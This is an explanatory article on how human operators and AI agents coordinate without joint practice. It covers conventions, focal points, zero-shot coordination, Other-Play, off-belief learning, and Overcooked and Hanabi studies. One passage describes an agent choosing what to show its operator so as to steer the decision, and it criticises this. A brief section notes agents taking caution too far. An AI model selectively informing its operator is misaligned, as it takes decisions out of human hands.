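# How human operators and AI agents coordinate when they have not trained together

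## What coordination without joint practice requires

People increasingly hand work to AI agents (systems that take actions to complete a task) with which they have never practised. For example, a developer might open a coding agent for the first time and ask it to fix a failing test in a payments program. The agent could repair the program, or it could rewrite the test so that the test passes. If it pauses and prints "ready", the developer may think the work is finished, when the agent's makers meant that it is waiting for permission to continue. Nobody has settled whether it should stop once the test passes or go on to fix two similar faults nearby. A pair that had worked together for a month would have settled who does what, what a signal means and when to stop, mostly without noticing. At a first meeting, the developer has to establish these things some other way. So does a police officer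 who has a few seconds to wave a driverless car away from a closed road. Both are operators here, meaning people who direct or supervise an agent or have authority over what it does in a given situation.

### Conventions and the odds of matching

Game theorists call a situation like this a coordination game, in which the parties want their actions to fit together and more than one combination would work. In the plainest example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to dine together and can go to either of two restaurants. Each gets 1 if they go to the same one and 0 if they don't, and neither cares which it is. The actions need not be identical. When a phone call drops, one person should call back while the other waits. If both call, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, nothing happens. A developer and a coding agent are usually in the callers'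 position, since one should edit a file while the other leaves it alone.

A convention is one of several workable ways of acting together, and it succeeds only if both sides follow it. Suppose two people, however competent and well-meaning, choose independently among *k* equally good conventions, and each is equally likely to pick any of them. The chance that both pick a particular convention is 1/*k*², and there are *k* conventions, so they match with probability *k* × 1/*k*² = 1/*k*. They match half the time with two conventions and one time in ten with ten.

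Two people who have not practised together match more often than chance if they lean toward the same convention. If each picks the first of two conventions with probability 0.8, they match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If one of them instead picks the second with probability 0.8, they match 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, which is worse than the 50% they would get by tossing coins. A first task often involves several such choices, and a pair that matches on each of three unrelated choices 68% of the time matches on all three only about 31% of the time.

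David Lewis explained in 1969 how groups overcome these odds, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his explanation as arguably still the received view in philosophy. For Lewis, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention when everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to, when they have roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes, and when each wants everyone to conform so long as nearly everyone does. There must also be a rival regularity that could have served the same purpose. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right is an example. Each driver keeps right because they expect the others to, and that expectation brings the 0.8 in the arithmetic above close to 1.

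A newcomer lacks the expectation and has to guess. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected to Lewis that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, as an isolated society might believe its language is the only possible one. This makes the newcomer's position look even worse. A developer who has worked in one team for ten years may not think to tell the agent that nobody there edits a test without asking, because the practice has never seemed like a choice.

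People can coordinate better than chance even when they have no convention to follow. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they couldn't arrange it beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, a solution that stands out as the natural one. He also asked 42 people to name heads or tails, trying to match an unseen partner, and 36 said heads. Two people drawn at random from that group would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if each had tossed a coin.

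Focal points depend on what the parties have in common. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which they have nothing in common to rely on. Two strangers must each pull one of ten unlabelled levers, and each earns 1 point if they pull the same one. Because they can only guess, the expected reward is 0.1. If one lever is instead worth 0.9 points, guessing among the other nine yields about 0.11, while choosing the worse lever yields 0.9, because it is the only one that both can single out. Strangers may therefore do far better by choosing a slightly worse option that both can identify.

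Experiments can test whether people and present-day agents find the same things salient. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 language models the multiple-choice matching questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each group's score was the chance that two randomly chosen members gave the same answer. When told to coordinate, the models in the main analysis did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. They did worst where the obvious answer depended on culture. Longer reasoning did not help, and one model often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. Prompting the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to match or exceed people's. These scores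 mostly measure agreement within each group, so models could agree perfectly with one another on an answer that few people would give.

### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Computer scientists have framed the design of agents that coordinate without joint practice as two related problems. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues named the older one ad hoc teamwork in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). It is the problem of designing an agent that can work with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on anything beforehand. In their example, a cyclist falls badly in a foreign park, and several strangers run to help without knowing who has a phone, who has first-aid training or who speaks which language. The designer controls only one member of such a team. The others may be old programs that nobody can change any more, or other people's robots. Stone and colleagues propose judging an agent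 by how well it scores when it replaces a randomly removed member in one team after another.

Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a person or an independently trained partner from the first encounter. Hu and colleagues describe a setting in which designers build their agents separately and the agents meet once, without time to revise their strategies. They distinguish this from ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent usually learns about its teammates while playing and its designer must accept any partner. A zero-shot agent's strategy is fixed before play, and its designer may assume that the partner was also built to coordinate with strangers.

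Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all parties receive identical rewards. In their view, ad hoc teamwork also allows teammates to have their own goals, provided these don't conflict with the common task. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, consider even "ad hoc teamwork" too narrow a name, since much of the research concerns strangers whose aims only partly agree.

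For somebody setting up a pairing, the more useful distinction is probably how long the partners have together. The developer has an afternoon and can use a misunderstanding in the first ten minutes to guide the rest of the work, while the police officer has little time with the car beyond the first encounter. Zero-shot coordination assumes a partner designed to work with strangers, and neither person fits that assumption, so a good score between two zero-shot agents is weak evidence of how well either agent would work with a human.

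### Common ground and shared mental models

However long they work together, the two sides need some common ground, which is what both know, and know that the other knows, about the task and each other. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) applies this idea, from the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on conversation, to teams. For example, when a relay runner coming up behind a teammate shouts "stick", the teammate reaches back an open hand. One word is enough because both know the routine and each can count on the other knowing it.

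The second half of the definition, that each party knows the other shares the knowledge, is easy to neglect. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues describe a driver, Bob, who means to follow Alice home from a party. If a go-between tells Alice about the plan but Bob never hears whether she agreed, the plan can easily fail even though both know it. Bob may decide that Alice is lost and give up when she turns down side streets, and Alice may decide that Bob now knows the way when he takes a wrong turn. A rules file in a code repository can create the same problem if the agent has loaded it but the developer who wrote it can't tell.

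In this account, common ground has three parts: what the parties bring with them, what has happened so far in the work, and the present state of the task. Strangers start with little in common, and an operator who returns from lunch has missed some of what happened. The parties have to work at maintaining common ground throughout the task. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander still telephoned one of his staff, because he could not tell from the display whether that person had noticed the event.

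A mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves and what it will do next. Team members have a shared mental model when their pictures of the task and of one another agree closely enough to produce the same expectations. Two people can hold matching pictures without either knowing it, in which case they lack common ground. Shared mental models and common ground cover much of the same information. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues say the most important things to know about a partner are its role, the routines it can carry out, its skills, its goals, and its current "stance", such as how tired or pressed for time it is. People often fill gaps in this knowledge by asking what they themselves would do, but Klein, Woods and colleagues warn that this usually fails with machines.

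An operator and an agent can't share everything, nor do they need to. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a way to decide what they should share, based on where one side's work depends on the other's. For example, if a developer must approve every change to the database, both the developer and the agent need to know which changes affect it. But the agent doesn't need to report the order in which it reads files if nothing the developer does depends on it.

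### Observability, predictability and directability

Common ground breaks down as the work proceeds, so the human and the agent also need ways to renew it. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, held that designers must build systems from the start so that people can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and can redirect it when they need to. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues included mutual predictability, directability and common ground in their list of requirements. Johnson and colleagues then built a design method around observability, predictability and directability.

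Observability means each side can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the task. A coding agent provides this by showing which files it has changed and which test is running. Predictability means each side's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around. If the agent always runs the full set of tests before it reports a fix, the developer doesn't need to run them again. Directability is how much one side can influence what the other does during the work. For example, when the developer types "leave the database alone" halfway through, the agent drops that part of its plan and keeps the rest.

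Johnson and colleagues intend observability, predictability and directability to apply to both the human and the agent. Observability is lacking for the agent, for example, when it can't tell whether a silent developer is reading its proposal or has left. They recommend only enough of each to support the particular points at which the two depend on each other, since a flood of status messages can hide the one that matters.

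### How an operator differs from an equal teammate

Researchers dispute whether an agent should be called a "teammate" at all, and its relationship with the operator is unequal. The operator has authority, so the developer can refuse a change, withdraw the agent's access or end the session. The operator is also accountable. If the payments program charges customers twice, the company will question the developer who approved the fix. Yet the operator often has less information than the agent, which may have searched four hundred files while the developer read a six-line summary.

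Research on ad hoc teamwork usually assumes that an agent has no control over its teammates and must take their ways of acting as given, which Mirsky and colleagues list as a defining condition. An operator has more control, because the operator can set rules that bind the agent before work starts and change them later.

A gap in information also matters differently when the less informed party holds the authority. Stone and colleagues describe a game in which two players take turns pulling one of three levers with uncertain payoffs. One player, the teacher, knows the average payoffs and can pull any lever. The learner can pull only the two worse ones, and always pulls whichever has given the best results so far. The teacher sometimes does well to give up a good pull to show the learner which of its two levers is better. A later article, *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (Stone, Kaminka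 and colleagues, 2013), extends the idea to other cases in which the better-informed agent tries to influence its teammate for their joint benefit. Such influence is harmless between equals who share a goal. But an agent that chooses what to show its operator so as to get the decision it thinks best has in effect taken over that decision. The operator needs the information that bears on the choice, including whatever counts against the agent's proposal.

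### What can stand in for rehearsal

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues list four devices, taken from Clark, that people use to coordinate: explicit agreement, convention, precedent set during the work, and the salience of the next move. None requires the parties to have trained together. For an operator and an unfamiliar agent, these devices reduce to three sources of coordination: prior knowledge, explicit communication, and adaptation during the task.

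Prior knowledge includes conventions, focal points and anything either side has learned about partners of that kind. Motorists coordinate with strangers at high speed using little more than rules and standard signals. Klein, Woods and colleagues observe that bureaucracies with high staff turnover similarly use explicit procedures to make up for missing shared experience. Prior knowledge takes almost no effort to use in the moment, but it fails when the two sides have learned different things, and they may not find out until the work has gone wrong.

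A single explicit message can reduce *k* possible conventions to one, provided the other side receives it and understands it as intended. Communicating takes time and attention, though, and nobody can spell out every choice in advance, especially those they don't recognise as choices.

Partners who have not trained together can adapt by using evidence from the interaction itself. Stone and colleagues give the example of footballers who join a pick-up game abroad without speaking the language. They watch, try things, and may kick with the left foot early on to show the others that they can. Some attempts will fail along the way. If two strangers choose at random again after every miss, they need *k* attempts on average to match on one of *k* conventions, which is tolerable for the layout of a report but not for the deletion of customer records. Adaptation can also fail because both sides are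 doing it. If an operator and an agent pick different conventions and each switches to the other's, they miss again, and they will keep missing for as long as both keep switching.

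## Training an agent not to rely on private conventions

An agent can rely on conventions that a person working with it for the first time has no way of knowing. The usual cause is self-play, training an agent with copies of itself as partners. Self-play produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker, but on cooperative tasks it tends to produce agents that work almost perfectly with their copies and badly with everyone else.

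### How self-play produces a private code

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) use a small game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can signal with a light bulb at no penalty, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, a wrong one loses them 10, and declining to guess earns them 0.5.

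Suppose one program plays both parts and learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating more often those that led to reward. At first the light carries no information. But by chance, Alice's copy will switch it on slightly more often for cats, or Bob's copy will guess "cat" slightly more often when it is on. Games in which these two habits coincide earn more reward than the rest, so training strengthens both, and each habit makes the other more rewarding. The pair ends up with "light on means cat" and earns 10 every time. Another training run, starting from different random numbers, is just as likely to end with "light on means dog". Training penalises neither code, because the partner always shares it.

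Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs this way and then matched every Alice with every Bob. About half the pairings earned 10 and the other half lost 10, so the average was near 0. Alice could have earned 5 with any Bob who looks before guessing by removing the barrier, but she had learned not to because she could earn 10 with the Bob she trained with.

Private habits do much less harm in a competitive game than in a cooperative one. If a chess program plans for its opponent's best play and the opponent plays something else, the program can only gain, but when a partner does something unexpected, both sides lose out. In an example from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), an agent aims for an outcome worth 8 points, assuming the person will make the matching move, but the person makes the other move and they get 1 point.

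### Overcooked: agents that had never met a person

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks sharing a kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, and carry it on a dish to the serving counter, which earns both of them 20 points. The five kitchen layouts pose different problems. For example, one is so cramped that the cooks easily collide, and in another neither cook can serve a soup without the other's help.

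The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split them into two sets. They trained a human proxy, a model that imitates people, on each set. They used one proxy as a training partner and kept the other for testing. Some agents trained only with copies of themselves, and others trained in a population of three agents. A third group began with self-play and then, in most kitchens, moved gradually to training with the training proxy.

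The self-play and population agents scored very well with their usual partners. With the test proxy, they struggled to match even a program that imitated human play, while the agents trained with a proxy did much better. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent for all five kitchens. The proxy-trained agent scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, its advantage over both self-play (p = 0.01) and the population method (p < 0.01) was statistically significant.

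The self-play agents' mistakes often came from rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and stood waiting for a soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if traffic flowed one way on each stretch, and they kept bumping into people until the person gave way. Some people learned to work around these habits, which probably explains why the gap was smaller with people than with the proxy.

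The evidence against self-play is less clear-cut than the main result suggests. Carroll and colleagues excluded games in which participants seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooking. When those games were included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06). The proxy also behaved more erratically than a self-play partner, so training with it may have helped partly by exposing the agent to more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be the main reason but could not rule it out.

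### Hanabi: strangers from the same factory

The card game *Hanabi* makes the problem easier to measure, because players can communicate only through a few restricted moves. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The team must play each colour in ascending order and scores a point for every card it places, up to 25. The game ends after three wrong plays. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all of the partner's cards of a particular colour or number.

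Hints are scarce, so good teams give them extra meaning. A pair may agree that a hint about a card's colour also means "play it now". A self-play team can develop far odder codes. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, the 2020 paper that introduced the lever game, describes an agent that hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card". Its partner, from a separate training run, took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

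For that paper, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with the same self-play method, varying only the random starting point and the shape of the neural network. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 in cross-play, where agents from separate training runs play together. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a benchmark, had warned that a high self-play score is of little use if teammates must follow the strategy exactly. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) reported that self-play scores had later reached 24.61, but still described play with unfamiliar people as an unsolved problem.

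### Other-Play

Other-Play, the remedy that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, relies on a task's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling its situations, observations and actions without changing its rules or rewards. For example, swapping red and blue throughout a game of *Hanabi* leaves the game the same. A convention that treats red and blue differently would therefore work equally well with the colours swapped, and a stranger may well have learned the swapped version. Swapping 1s and 5s is not a symmetry, because players must place the 1s first.

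J(π₁, π₂) is the average score when one player follows strategy π₁ and the other follows π₂. Self-play searches for the pair of strategies that maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every symmetry φ, where φ(π₂) is the partner's strategy after relabelling. The agent therefore has to do well with a partner who may have learned any of the equivalent codes.

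The learning method needs only one small change. At the start of each practice game, the program draws a random relabelling for each player separately, and each player sees and acts through its own. In *Hanabi*, the five colours can be reordered in 120 ways. When one player hints red, the other may see a hint about green, so a convention such as "red means play your newest card" no longer improves the score, and training eliminates it.

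The lever game shows why this can favour an option that looks worse. Suppose each player chooses the 0.9 lever with probability *q* and otherwise pulls one of the nine that pay 1. Relabelling makes those nine interchangeable, so two players who both choose among them match one time in nine. The expected reward is therefore 0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9, which is highest when *q* is 1. Across 30 training runs, Other-Play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with partners they had not trained with, while self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed completely with new partners.

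In *Hanabi*, adding Other-Play to the self-play method raised the cross-play average from 2.52 to 15.32. An extra training exercise, in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable, raised it to 17.65 without Other-Play. Using both raised it to 22.07, so Other-Play accounts for only part of the improvement in the best result.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The members knew the game but were not experts, and were told nothing about either agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all three lives in 45% of games with the first and 85% with the second. (These averages include points earned before a team lost all its lives, whereas some other *Hanabi* studies score such games as zero.) The self-play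 agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so its scores with such similar agents were evidently a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

Relabelling doesn't eliminate every private code. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours doesn't disrupt this code because the meaning is the same whichever colour is hinted.

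### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, deals with such codes by changing how an agent interprets past actions. At each turn, the agent chooses the best action assuming that all past actions came from a fixed, uninformed strategy, usually random play, and that all future actions will come from the competent strategy it is learning. A random player would hint "green" whether or not the green card is playable, so the agent infers from the hint only that the card is green.

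In the pet game, if Bob treats the light as random, he has even odds of guessing right. A guess is then worth 0 on average, so he declines to guess and takes 0.5. Signalling therefore earns the pair 0.5, ending the game earns 1, and removing the barrier earns 10 − 5 = 5. Off-belief agents from separate runs all removed the barrier. An agent trained to play well with a random partner instead ends the game for 1 point, because a random Bob guesses blindly even when he can see the pet.

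*Hanabi* has far too many situations to work through this way, so Hu and colleagues first trained a model to estimate which cards a player might hold if every earlier move had been random. During the agent's training, the program repeatedly draws a possible hand from this model, tries the agent's action with that hand, and lets the partner respond competently. If the partner had hinted a colour to signal that the fifth card was playable, the fifth card in the redrawn hand could still be any card that the literal hints and visible cards allow, so obeying the code brings no reward. Hu and colleagues proved that a given starting strategy and randomness setting lead to only one result, so separate training runs should arrive at the same play.

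The method can then be repeated to train higher levels. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them, a level 3 agent as if a level 2 agent had, and so on. A level 2 agent can infer that a partner who avoids an apparently good move probably knows a reason not to make it. These inferences amount to conventions, but they follow from how the level below plays rather than from accidents of training.

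| Training method | With a copy | With a separate run | With a proxy trained on human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

At level 1, a team can score nearly 21 out of 25 in *Hanabi* without any conventions. Most of the further gain came at level 2, both with partners from separate runs and with the proxy.

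Removing private conventions seems to help an agent less than learning how people play. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports a contest in which 21 people each played two games with each of seven agents that had never trained with them. The winner, built on models of human decisions, averaged 16.5 points, 4 more than the agent trained with off-belief learning.

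Off-belief learning also depends on players taking turns. In the lever game both players move at once, so there are no past actions to reinterpret and the method reduces to self-play. Designers can avoid this by having the players choose one after the other in secret, but the result can depend on who chooses first.

### What a shared learning rule leaves open

Hu and colleagues argued in 2020 that Other-Play is the best learning rule for designers who can agree on a rule but not on labels. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues found a gap in this argument in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021). They defined a "label-free coordination game" in which each designer receives the same task with randomly chosen labels, trains a whole team on it, and contributes one member to a joint team. Other-Play is optimal in this game only if the strategies it might learn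 are compatible with one another, which is not guaranteed.

Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. The levers are indistinguishable, so the players match half the time in round one. After a match, they are certain to match again if both repeat their choice or both switch. If they choose at random again after a miss, either plan has an expected value of 0 in the first round and 0.5 in the second, for a total of 0.5. The two plans score equally under Other-Play, and in the experiments it learned each about equally often. But if one player repeats and the other switches, every match in round one leads to a miss in round two, and the expected total falls to −0.5.

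Treutlein and colleagues proved that a tie-breaking rule fixes this. Each designer trains several Other-Play strategies, scores them with a randomly generated function that all the designers share, and keeps the highest-scoring one. But they argued against this solution because a shared random function is itself an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination tries to avoid. They proposed instead that designers share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds, though they conceded that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. Coding details may matter less than this suggests, since Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, found no meaningful loss when they paired Other-Play agents across 11 implementations.

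Other-Play also needs a list of the task's symmetries. The colour symmetries in *Hanabi* are easy to spot, but finding symmetries is computationally hard in general (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022, *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*). In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) have a program learn them, and accept any relabelling that turns one best strategy into another, even if it alters the task's details. For example, one joint choice may score a point immediately and another may score it a step later. An exact symmetry cannot swap these choices, although two agents could easily settle on different ones. Agents trained with the wider class coordinated better with strangers than agents trained with exact symmetries. Muglich and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting strategies can still fall into groups that clash, so the problem of ties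 remains.

Relabelling sometimes leaves an agent with no basis for choosing, as when two agents must pick the same card and no card stands out. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), agents facing this problem can observe each other's attention and settle on a card during play.

### People bring conventions of their own

These methods work best with a partner built the same way, but human operators don't regard labels as interchangeable. To most developers, for example, red test output means failure and green means success. An agent trained to treat the two colours as equivalent would lose a convention that it and the developer could have relied on from the start.

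In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured how much people rely on such shared meanings in *Hanabi*. For each of 9,017 plays in 425 online games, they calculated how likely the play was to fail if the player knew only the visible cards and what the hints literally revealed. People's plays failed 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. The gap was 1.6 points for level 1 off-belief agents and 21.7 points for level 5 agents. A partner who tends to hint playable cards would also produce a gap, so the measure doesn't prove that players had agreed on anything.

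Much of the remaining difference came from hints about one card that prompt the partner to play another. When people played a card straight after a colour hint about a different one, their failure rate was 61 percentage points below the literal prediction, while the level 5 agent's was 14 points below. Such plays made up under 3% of the total, and no level of agent learned to use them as people do. A level 1 agent would presumably not recognise that the hint was a prompt to play another card.

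People used conventions more than the agents did, but their games averaged 18.52 points, while level 5 agents averaged 24.16 with copies of themselves. Not every human partner would understand the indirect hints, because the hints belong to a system that one community of players publishes and teaches. To be useful to an operator, an agent needs to learn the conventions of the group it will work with, and training that only removes private codes can't teach them.

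### Language models invent private codes too

A language-model agent can usually attempt a task from a written description, without practising against copies of itself, but it may still invent a code that its partner doesn't share. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave the pet game to a range of models and told them that their partners would be independently developed agents. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that any code would be arbitrary, then leaned towards "light on means cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that the natural convention was "light on means dog". Pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points they could have scored by removing the barrier.

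When the researchers asked models to write programs for both players, many matched animals to light settings by alphabetical order, which reverses in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75% of the time, but when told that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time. Otherwise, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often with more reasoning effort.

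Hayler and colleagues propose a short written principle that independent developers could all put in their agents' prompts. An agent following it avoids any signal that an equivalent signal could replace, and any division of roles that the players could just as well reverse. With this principle in the prompt, the models consistently removed the barrier. It lowered the failure rate in six of nine small coordination tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped less when agents wrote whole programs in advance.

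The tests paired AI agents with one another, so they don't show how well the principle works with people. The principle still suggests that a coding agent working with a new developer should, by default, show the proposed change and ask whether to apply it. This takes longer than printing "ready", just as removing the barrier takes longer than switching on the light, but the developer doesn't have to guess what the agent's makers meant by the word.

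An agent can also take this caution too far. The principle led models to keep choosing the safe option even in tasks where the partners could have established a convention as they played. Hayler and colleagues note that off-belief learning would behave similarly, because it treats the whole history as random and so discards any understanding the partners have just reached. They still prefer this fault to relying on arbitrary codes, which fails more badly. But a developer who has approved the same kind of change three times will reasonably expect the agent to have learned from those approvals.

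## Training an agent to adapt to unfamiliar people

An agent without private codes has fewer habits that could confuse a stranger, but it still knows nothing about that person. One developer wants to read a plan before the agent edits any files, while another wants a test fixed quickly, without questions. Researchers have mostly tried to prepare agents for such differences by training them with a range of simulated partners, then testing them with people they have never met.

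### Practising with a varied population

Later methods follow the pattern of Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021. It trains an agent in two stages, without recordings of people. The designer first runs self-play several times from different random starting points, so that each run develops its own habits, and saves copies of the agents from the start, middle and end of training. These copies represent partners with different levels of skill, according to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026). The designer then freezes the copies and trains one new agent to get the highest average score with partners drawn from them.

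*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game to illustrate how training with a pool of partners helps. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points when they stand on different green squares, one at the top and one at the bottom. A self-play pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, which fails when red meets a blue player that also learned to go up. An agent that has practised with both kinds of partner can learn to take whichever square the other player leaves free. The Fictitious Co-Play agent did better with new partners than the self-play agent did, but it failed once the researchers moved the squares.

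An agent trained to maximise its average performance across partners can still fail with particular ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this cooperative incompatibility in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. Their method repeatedly measures how well the strategies in the pool work together and concentrates training on the partners with whom the agent cooperates poorly. In a study of 130 people playing the cooking game *Overcooked*, participants preferred the resulting agent to its rivals on several measures, including how well they understood its intentions.

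### Finding more partners

A pool of saved agents covers only the habits that its training runs produced. One way to extend it is to build a generative model of partners, as Liang and colleagues did in 2024 with GAMMA. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes how such models work. One network compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers that represents the partner's style. A second network predicts the partner's next action from those numbers and the game so far. To create a new partner, the program draws a list of numbers at random and uses the second network to choose the partner's actions. This can produce any number of partners, but they will probably resemble the players in the recordings, who are often simulated agents.

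Jha and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, changes the kitchen instead of the partner. The agent trains only with copies of itself, but a program keeps generating new kitchens from up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ possibilities. A habit such as always walking clockwise doesn't help in a kitchen with nothing to walk around, so the agent has to learn something more general, such as keeping out of the other cook's way. When Jha and colleagues tested agents in 100 new kitchens, those trained in a single kitchen by Fictitious Co-Play scored zero.

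They also recruited 80 people, 40 for each of two kitchens that the Cross-Environment agent had never seen. The agent scored significantly higher than the Fictitious Co-Play agent, even though the Fictitious Co-Play agent had trained in those kitchens. It scored lower than an agent trained there with E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner sometimes acts at random and the agent learns to predict its partner's actions. But people rated the Cross-Environment agent as more adaptive and less frustrating than the others, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that readily fits in with people will also go along with their poor strategies, which lowers the score.

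*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that trains an agent on the combinations of kitchen and partner in which it scores worst. The partners are earlier versions of the agent. When paired with 20 student volunteers, agents trained this way scored best in four of five unfamiliar kitchens, but not in the hardest. The researchers note that selecting for low scores can produce combinations too difficult for the agent to learn from.

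State-Blocked Coordination, described in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), creates weaker partners by discouraging them from entering certain states. A partner receives its normal reward minus a penalty that grows as it approaches a blocked state. If the blocked state lies on the partner's usual route to the pot, for example, the partner learns another route and still does the job competently, but less efficiently. The main agent then practises partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners, without knowing which states are blocked.

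Blocking the wrong state can make a partner useless. For example, a partner that can't pick up a plate can't serve soup. The program therefore estimates how much each block would lower the score and gradually chooses the damaging ones less often. In Counter Circuit, a kitchen with a long central counter, the full method scored 168 with partners from separate training runs, compared with 119 when it chose blocks uniformly and 38 when it used no blocked partners.

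| Training method | Counter Circuit, with a copy | Counter Circuit, with a separate run | Coordination Ring, with a copy | Coordination Ring, with a separate run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 | 32 | 287 | 41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 103 | 107 | 159 | 166 |
| GAMMA | 66 | 74 | 143 | 142 |
| E3T | 121 | 38 | 181 | 98 |
| Cross-Environment Cooperation | 82 | 52 | 203 | 175 |
| State-Blocked Coordination | 246 | 168 | 333 | 316 |

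These average scores come from Kang and colleagues, who also had 40 people play 60-second games. In those games, State-Blocked Coordination did best in all five kitchens, with the fewest collisions per delivery.

The exact ranking is somewhat uncertain. In this table, Cross-Environment Cooperation does worse than Fictitious Co-Play in Counter Circuit, whereas Jha and colleagues found that it did clearly better with people across the same two kitchens. Each team ran the competing methods itself, and Kang and colleagues tuned their own method for each environment. The gap between self-play and the better methods is too large for such differences to explain, but they may affect the order among the better methods.

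### People adapt back

The partners in a standard population are frozen. They may react to what is happening in the kitchen, but they don't change their approach when the agent keeps getting in their way. People change theirs, as some of Carroll and colleagues' participants did with rigid self-play agents.

An agent that has never trained with a partner who also adapts can mistake a temporary choice for a fixed habit. Suppose a developer usually reviews changes one file at a time, and the agent starts sending them that way. Meanwhile, the developer has noticed that the agent had been sending large batches, and has set aside an hour to review everything together. Each has adapted to the other's earlier behavior, so they still don't match.

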